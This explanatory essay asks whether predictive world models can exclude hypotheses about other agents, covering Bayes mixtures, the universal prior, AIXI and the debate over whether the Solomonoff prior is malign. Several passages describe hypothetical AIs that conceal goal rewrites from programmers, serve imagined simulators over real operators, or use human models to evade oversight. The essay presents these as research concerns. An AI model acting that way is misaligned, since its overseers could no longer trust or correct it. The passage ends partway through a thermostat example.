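# Can a world model be made free of hypotheses about other agents?

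## What a world model is, and what leaving other agents out could mean

A world model is a set of hypotheses about where a predictor's observations come from, each weighted by its plausibility. The predictor forecasts its next observation by combining the hypotheses' predictions according to their weights. Weather services and self-driving cars rely on something similar, though engineers rarely write the weights out. Most surroundings worth predicting contain agents (people, animals, companies, other AI systems), so a good world model usually includes them too.

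Some researchers in AI safety would like to build powerful predictors that have no hypotheses about other agents. They worry that a system that reasons about other minds could learn to manipulate people, or could come under the influence of a mind it imagines. Whether such a predictor is possible depends on what it means for a hypothesis to contain an agent, which can mean several different things.

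### Prediction by weighted hypotheses

Suppose a camera on a lamp post above a street sends one bit a minute, 1 if a car is in view and 0 if not. The predictor starts with three hypotheses. On the coin hypothesis, cars come and go at random, and each bit is 1 with probability 1/2. On the parked-car hypothesis, every bit is 1. On the traffic-light hypothesis, the bits alternate, starting with 1. The prior weights, meaning the weights before any data, are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The predictor's forecast is the weighted average of the three hypotheses' forecasts, so the probability that the first bit is 1 is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/4.

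Now two bits arrive, both 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the data, then divides by the sum of these products (here 3/8) so that the new weights sum to one.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of 1, 1 | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| Parked car | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Traffic light | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

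The probability that the next bit is 1 is now 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write the general rule as

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu(x) = \frac{w_\nu\, \nu(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

where $x$ is the data so far, $\nu(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gives to it, $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of $\nu$ and $w_\nu(x)$ its weight after the data. They call $\xi$ the Bayes mixture.

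No term in the sum is negative, so $\xi(x)$ is never smaller than $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$. If we score a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the mixture's total score is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w_\nu)$ bits worse than that of any hypothesis $\nu$ in it. For the parked car that is 2 bits, no matter how long the car stays there. If the true process has positive weight in the mixture, the mixture's forecasts of the whole future also converge to the true probabilities, with probability one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) traces this theorem to Blackwell and Dubins in 1962. The theorem holds even if the process changes over time or includes other agents who are learning.

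Neither guarantee holds when the true hypothesis is missing from the set. Suppose the street repeats a pattern of two minutes with a car and one without. The third bit is then 0, which rules out the parked-car hypothesis. Only the coin is left, so the predictor forecasts 1/2 forever, even though the pattern is regular.

### Processes, policies and agents

All three hypotheses are stochastic processes, which are rules that give the probability of each next observation, given the past ones. A deterministic rule is the special case that puts all the probability on one outcome. Rathmanner and Hutter stress that any complete probability distribution over sequences of observations counts as a hypothesis, even without an underlying mechanism. For the purposes of Bayesian learning, they don't distinguish between a hypothesis, a model and an environment.

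A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, usually with some randomness allowed. An agent is a system that chooses its outputs for their expected effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agents from other systems by whether they would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had changed. A rock that happens to block a pipe would be no different if the pipe were wider. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian counts as an agent and a fallen branch that stops the same car does not, though formal tests of agency disagree about harder cases.

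A policy is also a rule from past observations to probabilities, so it is the same sort of mathematical object as a stochastic process. Meulemans and colleagues use this to treat other agents as part of the environment. They take the environment that several agents share, plug in the policies of all but one, and average over what those others privately see. The result is a "personal environment" for the remaining agent, an ordinary process that turns its actions into observations. To a camera, a street full of drivers and a street full of blowing leaves are therefore both processes that emit pixels, and a distribution over pixels doesn't mark anything as an agent. One can look for an agent in a hypothesis only after somebody has written it in a form with parts, usually a computer program in this field.

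### The universal prior and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, proposed in 1964 to start from every program there is instead of a short list. His universal prior gives a string of observations $x$ the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

$U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The sum runs over the minimal programs whose output begins with $x$, meaning those that would no longer produce $x$ if bits were cut off the end. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that if you choose each bit of a program by flipping a fair coin and then run the program, $M(x)$ is the probability that the output starts with $x$. A particular 10-bit program turns up on average once in 1,024 tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so a short program contributes far more to $M(x)$ than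 a long one.

To forecast whether the next bit is a 1, we divide $M(x1)$ by $M(x)$. The forecast depends on the programming language, because the language determines which programs are short. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a long run of zeros. A program that prints 0 forever is shorter in an ordinary language than one that counts to ten and then switches to ones, so the prior favours another zero, but the switching program is shorter in a sufficiently contrived language. Different languages lead to the same forecasts given enough data. But no computer can calculate $M$ exactly, and Neth shows that computable approximations to it do not always converge on each other.

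The programs in the sum are deterministic, but the prior also handles random processes. Someone who is 60% sure that a cat is behind the left door and a dog behind the right is mixing two deterministic hypotheses, and the mixture behaves like a random process. Rathmanner and Hutter report that one can instead sum over all the stochastic processes that a computer can approximate from below, weighting each by 2 to the power of minus its description length. The two sums agree up to a constant factor.

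The universal prior therefore contains every computable account of the street, including programs in which people drive to work and programs in which somebody elsewhere is simulating the street. Some researchers argue that the simulation programs could control important predictions, which would make the prior malign.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design from 2000, adds actions and rewards. In the version set out in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), the agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The programs in the mixture now take the actions as input and are still weighted by length. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards under that mixture. Its own policy is not part of the world model, so any agent inside a hypothesis is another agent. AIXI is not computable,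 and the mixture contains no environment with a second AIXI in it, so AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to predict one. Meulemans and colleagues widen the set of hypotheses to include such agents. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents AIXI, which cannot itself be run, as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate.

### Three ways for a hypothesis to contain an agent

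In another version of the lamp post example, the camera sends full video. A grey car approaches the crossing and a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

A hypothesis can describe agents as objects in the world. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that a predictor of camera images needs a model of the camera and the world around it, because anything out of shot may later affect the picture. A program that models the street might therefore keep an entry for the driver of the grey car: her position, her speed, the fact that she is on her way to work, and a 98% chance that she brakes for someone within twenty metres. Although this entry is about an agent, the program only looks it up in a table and does not weigh one outcome against another.

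A hypothesis can also compute its predictions by running an agent-like program. To predict whether the grey car will turn left or right, the program could take the driver's destination, estimate how long each possible route would take and return the fastest, which is a small version of what the driver does. In *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that the model that most precisely predicts a person may be a simulation detailed enough to be a person itself. An agent-like program also doesn't have to depict anyone. In his notes on what AI systems might run internally, Yudkowsky suggests that even the most efficient way to allocate memory on a computer cluster could be a complete agent with a model of itself. By the same reasoning, a program that forecasts the shadows on an empty street might run an agent internally.

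Under simulator hypotheses, agents elsewhere produce the observations. Hubinger and colleagues contrast two ways for a model to represent its cameras. It may treat them as specific physical devices whose workings it knows at least roughly. Or it may treat the source of its data as unknown, as Solomonoff's method does, and then the candidates include "my data is actually being produced by simulated cameras". On such a hypothesis, the grey car is a pattern in somebody's computer, which the operators can change whenever they like. Until they do, the frames may exactly match those of the ordinary physical hypothesis. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, adds a reason why a predictor might give weight to such hypotheses. A distant superintelligence could run many copies of an AI, and the original would have no way to tell that it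 was not one of them.

Removing one of these need not remove the others. Suppose an engineer deletes every entry for a driver or a pedestrian. The model still has to predict where the cars go, and a program that searches for the fastest route and labels the result "motion of grey object" predicts this as well as before, so the agent-like computation remains. The deletion also leaves a simulator hypothesis in place, because the simulated street need not contain any drivers or pedestrians.

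Suppose instead that the engineer forbids any search or planning inside a hypothesis and allows only fixed tables. The tables would still include the driver and her 98%, and they could also include a one-in-a-thousand chance that the people running the simulation will blank the picture at noon.

The engineer could instead fix the source of the data, so that every hypothesis must treat the camera as this device on this lamp post. This rules out hypotheses in which the camera is simulated, but it doesn't remove the drivers, whether they are represented as entries in a table or as programs that plan routes.

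### Why anyone would want agents out

The motives for leaving out other agents concern different kinds of agent. The worry about manipulation is mostly about detailed descriptions of humans. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay from the AI safety community, describes an AI that designs a city's transit system, which human judges then inspect and approve. Their approval is decent evidence that the design is good if the AI has no model of people. But if it has a detailed model of them, the design may be good or may merely suit the judges, just as a student who has drilled past papers can pass an exam without knowing the subject. The same knowledge would help a system hide its activities or find loopholes its overseers are likely to miss.

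Threats can come from minds that an AI only imagines. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, describes an AI that models what a hostile superintelligence would do and concludes that something terrible will happen unless it rewrites its own goals and hides the change from its programmers. The page recommends that the first advanced AI not think about aliens at all, because no known task for a limited AI requires it. One reply there called the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning", since it would matter only if speculating about aliens were a faster way to reach powerful AI than ordinary research. A response to that reply said the danger arises when a system has a great deal of computing power that its design keeps it from using, and something smaller, hostile and unrestrained is running inside it.

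Simulated suffering concerns programs that the predictor actually runs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested calling this problem "mindcrime". If the best model of a person is detailed enough to feel pain, a predictor that tries out many possible versions of each passer-by and deletes the ones that fit badly may do harm on a large scale. Yudkowsky notes that there can be more models than real people. He grants that an efficient predictor might work with probabilities over many possible people without computing any one of them in full, but he does not think this rules out the harm.

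The last motive is containment, which means limiting an AI's effects by restricting its outputs, its surroundings or its knowledge. Arbital argues that a rule against keeping a hostile superintelligence nearby should also cover any simulated inside the AI, because these might escape the program that runs them. An agent behind the data would not need to escape, because it could influence the AI's predictions, which are the one thing the operators let out. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a predictor that treats its data as coming from a simulation could output nearly anything the simulators wanted.

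## How simulators enter the universal prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a blog post that the universal prior is malign. He reasoned that some of the short programs in the prior produce whole universes, and that intelligent beings evolve in a few of them. The programs themselves contain no description of an agent. The beings could make part of their universe match our observations up to the moment of an important decision, and then change that part. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) spells out the argument, quantifies parts of it and collects objections.

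### From a short program to a steered forecast

The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs. Xu lists four programs that would all predict what a person types next. One simulates the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and another the whole universe from its beginning. The last simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and prints what the typist does in their simulation. The larger simulations need extra bits to locate the typist, but they need not be longer programs, because the starting state of a universe may be much simpler than the present state of the Earth.

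The shortest program that produces a given output could be one that simulates another universe. Xu compares this to a joke version of the programming language Python in which you have to type every letter of code ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so you can type the four letters of "exec" ten times each and put an ordinary program in the quotation marks. Almost every program is shortest when written this way. If the joke language had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass it.

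Suppose the city that owns the lamp-post camera uses the universal prior to predict its footage. One morning it will use the forecast to decide whether to switch on a powerful new AI. The prior includes a short program that consists of some laws of physics, a starting state, and a rule for which part of the resulting universe to print. Life evolves in this universe. Xu thinks this would be fairly common, since evolution is a simple regularity that probably appears under many different laws. The inhabitants spread and control more and more of their surroundings.

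The inhabitants also do physics and discover that the laws of their universe are very simple. A short program would therefore produce their universe, and anybody who uses the universal prior must give that program noticeable weight. So they ask which parts of their universe such a program would print. Xu gives an example in which a program simulates our universe and, starting in the year 2100, prints a 1 for every hour in which there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 for every other hour. We could control the output by moving iron around. That program is long and so has very little weight, so the inhabitants would look for simpler rules for choosing what to print and take control of whatever those rules select.

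Next the simulators look for places in other universes where somebody is about to make an important decision with the universal prior, and work out what data that person has. One such place is the city, so they copy the footage of the street into their output. Bayes' rule eliminates every program that gets a frame wrong, but theirs survives, along with the ordinary physical account of the street. On the morning of the decision, they output whatever will lead the city to switch on an AI that shares their goals. Their influence is acausal, meaning it works only through one party's model of the other, and they never send the city a signal.

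### How long is the simulators' program?

This matters only if the simulators' program has a weight comparable to the ordinary account's. Xu estimates the program's length using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many neighbours are alive. Programmers who compete to write short code have fitted its rules into 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the 6-byte figure because simulators can concentrate on predictors whose language describes their universe briefly. He guesses that a starting pattern leading to intelligent life would fit in an eight-by-eight square, which takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes. He allows 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

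Xu compares this with the data that the predictor would have by the time of an important decision. The data would have to be enough to infer that somebody is using the universal prior, with a particular universal computer, for something that matters. He estimates that such data would come to a million bytes or more, which he concludes is more than enough to specify a universe whose inhabitants care about that decision.

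This comparison shows less than it seems to, because the relative weight of two programs depends only on the difference between their lengths. Adding 128 bits to a program divides its weight by $2^{128}$, whether the rest of the program is a kilobyte or a megabyte long. And a program much shorter than a million bytes can produce a million bytes of data if the data follow from simple laws.

The anthropic update gives the simulators an advantage to offset their 128 bits. They assume that someone is using the prior for an important decision, and they ignore every stream of data for which that is false. If they imitated all streams in the same proportions as the prior, they would trail the ordinary hypothesis by the full 128 bits. Each time they halve the set of streams they imitate, the remaining ones get twice the weight, which gains them one bit.

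Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours a given group of simulators. That gives an advantage of

$$\log_2 10^6 \approx 20 \text{ bits} \quad\text{to}\quad \log_2 10^9 \approx 30 \text{ bits}.$$

He adds that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, which gives the simulators another 10 bits. That brings their total gain to 30 to 40 bits, but on these two factors alone they are still at least 88 bits behind the ordinary hypothesis.

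The simulators could make up the rest with a shorter pointer, the part of a hypothesis that locates the observations within the universe. The observable universe has a volume of roughly 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, so picking out a random cubic metre takes about 268 bits. Suppose a trillion galaxies each contain one important predictor. Picking out one of those predictors takes only 40 bits, so simulators who consider nothing else save 228 bits, which is more than enough to specify a second universe. The trillion is a made-up figure for illustration, and an ordinary program could also use a cleverer pointer, such as "find a camera wired to a computer". Much of the argument since 2016 has been about whether a clever pointer takes more bits to specify than a universe that evolves people who do the pointing.

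Xu also considers an objection that he calls "malign implies complex". A program that predicts correctly for a while and then switches to something else should be longer than one that just keeps predicting correctly. For example, coding a switch at one particular bit among the first eight million takes up to 23 bits. Xu replies that the simulators' program contains no code for such a switch, because the simulators' decision to predict well until a certain moment follows from the physics and starting state that the program already specifies.

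### A real planet and its simulated copies

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on decision theory, made a different comparison, which Cole Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, calls the universe where someone is using the prior Predictoria and the universe of the simulators Adversaria. Dai supposes that both have the same laws of physics, $P$, but different starting conditions, $I_P$ and $I_A$. Adversaria has colonised its universe and runs a trillion simulations of the planet Predictoria. Each is a full physical reconstruction, with hidden nanobots that can interfere with crucial events. If $K$ stands for description length, the shortest program for the real planet has length

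$$K(P) + K(I_P \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the planet})$$

and the shortest program for one of the reconstructions has length

$$K(P) + K(I_A \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the simulation}).$$

The nanobots and other technology in Adversaria don't make the program any longer, because they develop from Adversaria's starting conditions. Some invented lengths show how the comparison works.

| Part of the program | Real planet | One simulated planet |
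|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Starting conditions | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Pointer | 250 bits | 250 bits |
| Total | 750 bits | 750 bits |

There are a trillion simulations, each with the same weight as the real planet, so the predictor gives the real planet a probability of about one in a trillion. If each simulated planet took $\log_2 10^{12} \approx 40$ more bits to describe than the real one, the real planet would be about as likely as all the simulations combined. If each took 50 more bits, the odds would be about a thousand to one in favour of the real planet.

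Dai's assumption of equal pointers is the most doubtful. The weights of all the places in a universe add up to at most one, so a civilisation can't gain weight indefinitely by running more copies. A commenter on Wyeth's essay denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. Dai's argument also requires civilisations like Predictoria to turn into civilisations like Adversaria fairly often. Dai thinks that those that do could each run enough simulations to more than make up for those that don't.

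Dai argues that the simulations need not lose weight as time passes and nothing strange happens, because the simulators can stop a simulation some time after interfering with it and use the computer to start another from an untouched copy. Wyeth replies that a hypothesis in which the simulators interfere must also specify when they do. Only 1,023 moments can have a description shorter than ten bits, and in general simple moments become rarer as history gets longer. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth grants that this could take many years, during which the possibility of interference might influence important decisions.

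### Can the simulators control what the program prints?

Some of the objections that Xu collects are about whether simulators could control the output. The simplest rules for reading a universe start at the beginning, long before there is any life to control the result. Other simple rules read a cell at every tick of the clock, perhaps too fast for anyone to keep up. Christiano replies that the ordinary hypothesis has the first problem too, since a camera on a lamp post is also a late and complicated thing to read from. Large numbers can have short descriptions, so a rule that starts at some enormous time need not be much longer than one that starts at zero. To keep up with a fast rule, the simulators could work out their message in advance and broadcast it quickly later, unless their physics forbids it. They would then use the simplest channel they can control.

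Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, raised a more basic difficulty. The program can be thought of as a machine with several paper tapes. The simulated universe exists on the work tapes, which the machine reads and rewrites. The machine writes its predictions on a separate output tape that it never reads, so nothing on that tape can affect the simulated universe. However good their science, the inhabitants therefore get no evidence about which events in their world cause the machine to print. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, there is an equally simple one that prints a 0. Most machines would also start printing long before life evolved. And if the inhabitants believe that their world exists only because its output has matched somebody's data, they would expect a deliberate mismatch to end it.

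Christiano answered with a story told from the point of view of a very old civilisation, which discovers that its physics is a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with 22 states. It has simulated many other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million of them defines a universal prior using Turing machines. So it spends a tiny fraction of its resources, which still amounts to a billion billion years of work, on the ways somebody might read its universe. It sends out particles at unprecedented energies, arranges matter in star-sized clumps and builds a quadrillion cameras, but nobody ever finds out whether any of this worked.

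On Christiano's account, the inhabitants have to guess how a Turing machine would read their universe, but whoever built the lamp-post camera gave that question no thought. A rule that reads the highest-energy events in a universe is probably shorter than one that reads a particular hard drive on Earth. The inhabitants also can't tell which signal will be read as 1 and which as 0, but this makes little difference. A civilisation that gets the code backwards prints nonsense, which the data soon rule out, so the uncertainty only halves the inhabitants' weight, and the camera's builder faces the same one-bit risk.

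Cohen then pointed out that a program could make the anthropic update without any inhabitants. It would search possible worlds for data streams that matter to some decision-maker and print those. Unlike a civilisation, it would have no reason to act against the user later. He estimated how many bits each approach would need.

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| Life that pursues goals | 18 bits |
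| An output that has not started before life arrives | 18 bits |
| A correct guess about the output | 40 bits, later 25 |
| A decision to imitate important data streams | 15 bits |
| A decision to betray the user | 5 bits |
| Total for the simulators | 96 bits, later 81 |
| The same search, programmed directly | 30 bits |

On these numbers, the harmless program is 51 bits shorter even after the revision. Christiano replied that for any program that searches for important predictors, there is a similar but simpler one that searches for some pattern an advanced civilisation could make, and that the civilisation would then make that pattern. He added that the 20 bits for the two decisions imply that only one civilisation in a million would try, which he found surprisingly low though not indefensible. Neither persuaded the other, and Cohen's own range for the direct program, 18 to 100 bits, was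 wide enough to support either side.

In August 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist raised a problem about running time. Simulators who want to influence a predictor have to simulate its universe. The programs the predictor considers include the one that produces the simulators' own universe, so their simulation contains a slower copy of themselves. By the time the simulation reaches the point where the predictor reads their output, the simulators' chance to choose that output has passed. They could avoid this loop by studying predictors that a real civilisation might build, but anyone who builds a predictor for practical use will prefer programs that finish quickly, and a program that has to run a whole universe first is far too slow. nostalgebraist concluded that simulators can influence the universal prior but cannot foresee how anyone will use it, and that they cannot influence the practical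 methods whose use they could foresee.

One reply to nostalgebraist was that you can steer a process without simulating it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signs of competence the officials trust, and display them, without simulating the government. Chess programs handle a similar regress (what I think you think I will do) by modeling the deeper levels crudely, and some play well even if they treat the deepest moves as random. nostalgebraist answered that small errors don't always have small effects. A simulated predictor contains an approximate prior, which contains simulators with a cruder approximation, and so on. Nobody has shown that the lower levels can't disrupt the top one.

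Part of the difficulty is that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. A program can approximate it from below, getting ever closer, and Meulemans and colleagues note that the universal mixture therefore belongs to its own set of hypotheses. So a computable universe can contain ever better approximations to the prior, but its inhabitants cannot calculate how close they are at any given time. Christiano has suggested a mathematical device, the reflective oracle, that would let programs reason consistently about predictors that contain them. One critic replied that such an oracle might give would-be manipulators only random noise about their own future. The disagreement will probably last until somebody models the whole loop between predictors and the programs they contain.

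### Would they bother?

Even if simulators could do all this, they might have better uses for their computers. Xu replies that the research takes a fairly fixed amount of effort, that simulators can use the results on many target universes, and that some universes have much more computing power than others. The plan requires far more computing power if the predictions depend on exact historical detail, because the simulators would then have to reproduce that history.

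Christiano thinks that a civilisation could also use fewer resources by acting only some of the time. If it carries out its plan with a probability of 1%, its weight falls by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. A civilisation that would otherwise have a thousand times the weight of the ordinary hypothesis would then have ten times the weight, which is still about 91% of their combined total. Saving resources this way is worthwhile only for a civilisation that would otherwise far outweigh the ordinary hypothesis.

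Different simulators also want different things, so their influences might cancel. If they all expect this, none of them has much reason to try. Xu answers that a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one universe may dominate any given decision. A program ten bits shorter than the next shortest has about a thousand times its weight. If a hundred universes had equal weight, each could try with a probability of one in a hundred and get a hundredth of the resources on average. They might also bargain acausally and push for a compromise, though this would be hard for civilisations that can't communicate.

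A predictor's owners might instead refuse to be influenced. If they would never do what simulators want, the simulators gain nothing by simulating them. One commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests on these grounds that the problem belongs to decision theory and has little to do with priors. Another replies that a malign hypothesis would look to the owner like predictions that most of the available actions will end in disaster, not like a demand from outside. To refuse, the owner would have to know which predictions to distrust, and judging that requires a prior.

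Xu describes a collective version of this refusal. If everyone realises that the universal prior is malign, nobody uses it, leaving nobody to influence. This fails as soon as one civilisation with a great deal of computing power starts using the prior before hearing the argument.

### An inductor that does not expect to be part of the world

Wyeth used to think the argument failed for a simpler reason. If the universal prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, and the prior is a good way to form beliefs, then we should too. Taking the simulators seriously would be ordinary good reasoning rather than the result of an attack.

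Wyeth partly changed his mind after conversations at a conference on agent foundations, because an inductor based on the universal prior does not start by assuming that it runs on a computer. Under the prior, its data might come from a robot's sensor, the inside of a star, or a random cloud of dust. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, but the inductor needs bits of information to learn that its observations come from an inhabited planet and from a machine that someone is using to make predictions. The simulator hypothesis already includes most of this information, because Adversaria cares only about decision-makers and never simulates dust.

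The question is then whether Adversaria's laws of physics take more bits to specify than a pointer to a particular predictor on a particular planet. Wyeth isn't sure, but he thinks they can't take many more. Adversaria is full of intelligent life, so a program that already contains it needs few further bits to define intelligence, and that definition makes the planet easy to find.

He compares the result to an argument for God, which holds that it would be surprising to find yourself a thinking being rather than a rock unless a thinking being made the universe and takes an interest in you. A person who knows how brains evolve need not be surprised. For an inductor that does not model itself as a physical thing, the surprise remains, and simulators would explain it.

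The mistake is hard to correct from within the prior. A computer can at least approximate every hypothesis in the prior, but the inductor's exact calculations are not computable, so no hypothesis describes a world in which the inductor performs them.

Wyeth still doubts that the attack would succeed. He lists several conditions that Adversaria would have to meet:

- Its laws must be simple and must lead to intelligent life. If a program had to spell out what intelligence is, it could use the same definition to point at the predictor directly, with no need for Adversaria.
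- Life must evolve fairly early. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, noticed that a pointer to a very late time may itself take too many bits.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about acausal influence over other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They need enormous computing power, and may need to coordinate with rival simulators, whom they would find hard to reason about.

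Predictoria, too, must be computable, and preferably simple, or Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include it. It must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately. Even if all of this holds, Wyeth thinks Adversaria would have no drastic advantage at the start and would lose probability over time. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", though he no longer sees an obvious flaw in the logic. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an online index of the debate that Demski last edited in February 2026, lists no contribution later than Wyeth's.

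### Attacks that do not need the universal prior

In 2007, before Christiano's post, Rolf Nelson proposed influencing hostile AIs by simulating them, as a defence for humanity. People would promise that if they ever built a friendly AI, they would have it simulate many hostile AIs and reward those that left humans some room. A real hostile AI could not rule out being in one of these simulations, so it might spare humans. Nelson's scheme relies only on the AI's uncertainty about whether it is simulated, and does not require short programs or pointers.

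In Yudkowsky's scenario, distant superintelligences would simulate so many copies of an AI that its most probable environment would be a simulation. Yudkowsky was especially worried about AIs whose goals refer to the causes of what they observe. Suppose an AI is built to serve whoever types at its keyboard. If it decides that most keyboards like its own are in simulations, then "whoever types" probably means a simulator, and the AI may serve the simulator instead of its real programmers.

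David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior. He imagines that humanity has a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and humans ask whether their president, looking back in ten years, is more likely to approve of having gone to war or of having given in. Humanity would win the war by any normal calculation. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at a pivotal moment, with nothing else around it, takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated moments for every real one. It also reasons that the aliens' values are probably more common among simulators than human values are. Simulators with those values would show a president who is pleased with surrender and unhappy with war. The oracle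 therefore predicts that the president is more likely to approve of giving in, so humanity gives up a planet.

Matolcsi thinks two things went wrong. First, the oracle and the humans were in different positions. A farmer on the surrendered planet can argue that nobody would simulate his hard life in detail just to fool an oracle, but the oracle believes that the farmer exists only as the one sentence it heard him speak. Second, the humans asked for a probability when they should have asked about expected value. The treaty affects the fate of many star systems in the real universe but almost nothing in a simulation that uses little compute, so humanity should act as if the situation were real even if it probably isn't. Asking about expected value would help with an oracle whose owners can state what they value, but not with an AI that is still learning its goals from people, since the simulators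 could mislead it about those too.

In a footnote, Matolcsi sets aside the questions that have occupied most of the debate about the universal prior. His argument doesn't depend on whether life can evolve in very short programs or reach simple output channels, because the simulators may live in a universe like ours and just run more simulations. The oracle needs only reasonable guesses about what is out there, and doesn't have to compute anything uncomputable. However, his version assumes that simulations of this particular kind outnumber real cases, and that the oracle considers itself equally likely to be any of them. He doubts that the argument will matter much in practice any time soon, since an honest oracle is hard to build for more ordinary reasons.

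Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, reached a similar view in a review posted beneath Xu's essay. Xu had suggested that the problem might come from the strangeness of the universal prior, and that a speed prior, which penalises slow programs, might reduce it. Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* also explores possible fixes. Kosoy thinks the threat extends to any sufficiently powerful AI that meets three conditions. The AI must favour simple explanations. Its hypotheses must refer directly to its own actions and observations, which she calls a cartesian approach. It must also reason well enough to work out which simple universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations want.

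To explain the second condition, Kosoy imagines that you wake up in a chalk circle with no memories, and wizards tell you that they have summoned you to save their world. You learn the world's physics, but you can't explain why you are the summoned being and not a wizard or a milkmaid. Supposing that the world is a simulation doesn't make its physics any simpler, but it makes your position much easier to explain, because simulators would take an interest in the one being on whom everything depends. A cartesian AI has to explain its observations from this same point of view, so each of its hypotheses needs a rule that connects the world to what the AI sees. The simulation hypothesis gets more weight than its rivals because the simulators make this rule short.

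A commenter objected that people don't behave like this. The commenter said that it is hard to be more than 95% sure of any argument about the distribution of universes, and that no such argument would persuade most of us to stab a relative. Kosoy replied that we have never seen a strong argument of this kind, such as one showing that the simulation hypothesis explains the exact values of some physical constants when nothing else does. The commenter also proposed that an AI should stop and ask for help whenever an exotic hypothesis conflicts with an ordinary one. She answered that if the AI stops for every small conflict it will never do anything, and that if it tolerates a margin the malign hypotheses will exceed it, because from the AI's point of view they are astronomically more likely. This assumes that the simulators save bits on the connecting rule, which Cohen and Christiano could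 not settle.

The universal prior is defined by a universal computer and a rule about program length, with no mention of agents. Its hypotheses include agents anyway, because some programs run for long enough, under suitable laws, for agents to evolve. A designer who wants to exclude agents therefore has to do more than leave them out of the specification.

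## Tests that try to tell agents from chance

A designer needs to recognise agents to keep them out of a world model. The probabilities a hypothesis assigns to observations are not enough to identify an agent, because an agent acting in its surroundings is itself a stochastic process.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, define both the agent and its surroundings by conditional probabilities. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action $y_t$, given the history so far. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation $x_t$, given the history and the latest action. If we multiply the two at every step and add up over all possible actions, we get

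$$P(x_{1:T}) = \sum_{y_{1:T}} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{<t})\; \mu(x_t \mid x_{<t}, y_{1:t})$$

The actions have dropped out, leaving an ordinary stochastic process.

### A thermostat and a cellar

Suppose a sensor reports a room's temperature once an hour. On one hypothesis, a thermostat controls a unit that can heat or cool. It aims for 20 degrees but also tries not to run the unit hard. When the temperature is $x$, it picks the change $y$ that minimises $(x + y - 20)^2 + y^2$. The best choice is $y = (20 - x)/2$, which takes the room halfway to 20. Draughts then raise the temperature by a degree with probability 1/4, lower it by a degree with probability 1/4, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

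Under the other hypothesis, the room is an unheated cellar surrounded by rock at 20 degrees. The same draughts blow through, and each hour the cellar's temperature moves halfway back to the rock's. Statisticians call this a mean-reverting process.

Suppose the readings are 24, 22, 22 and 21.

| Step | Temperature before draughts | Effect of draughts | Probability with thermostat | Probability in cellar |
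|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 22 | 22 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 22 to 22 | 21 | +1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 22 to 21 | 21 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Whole series | | | 1/16 | 1/16 |

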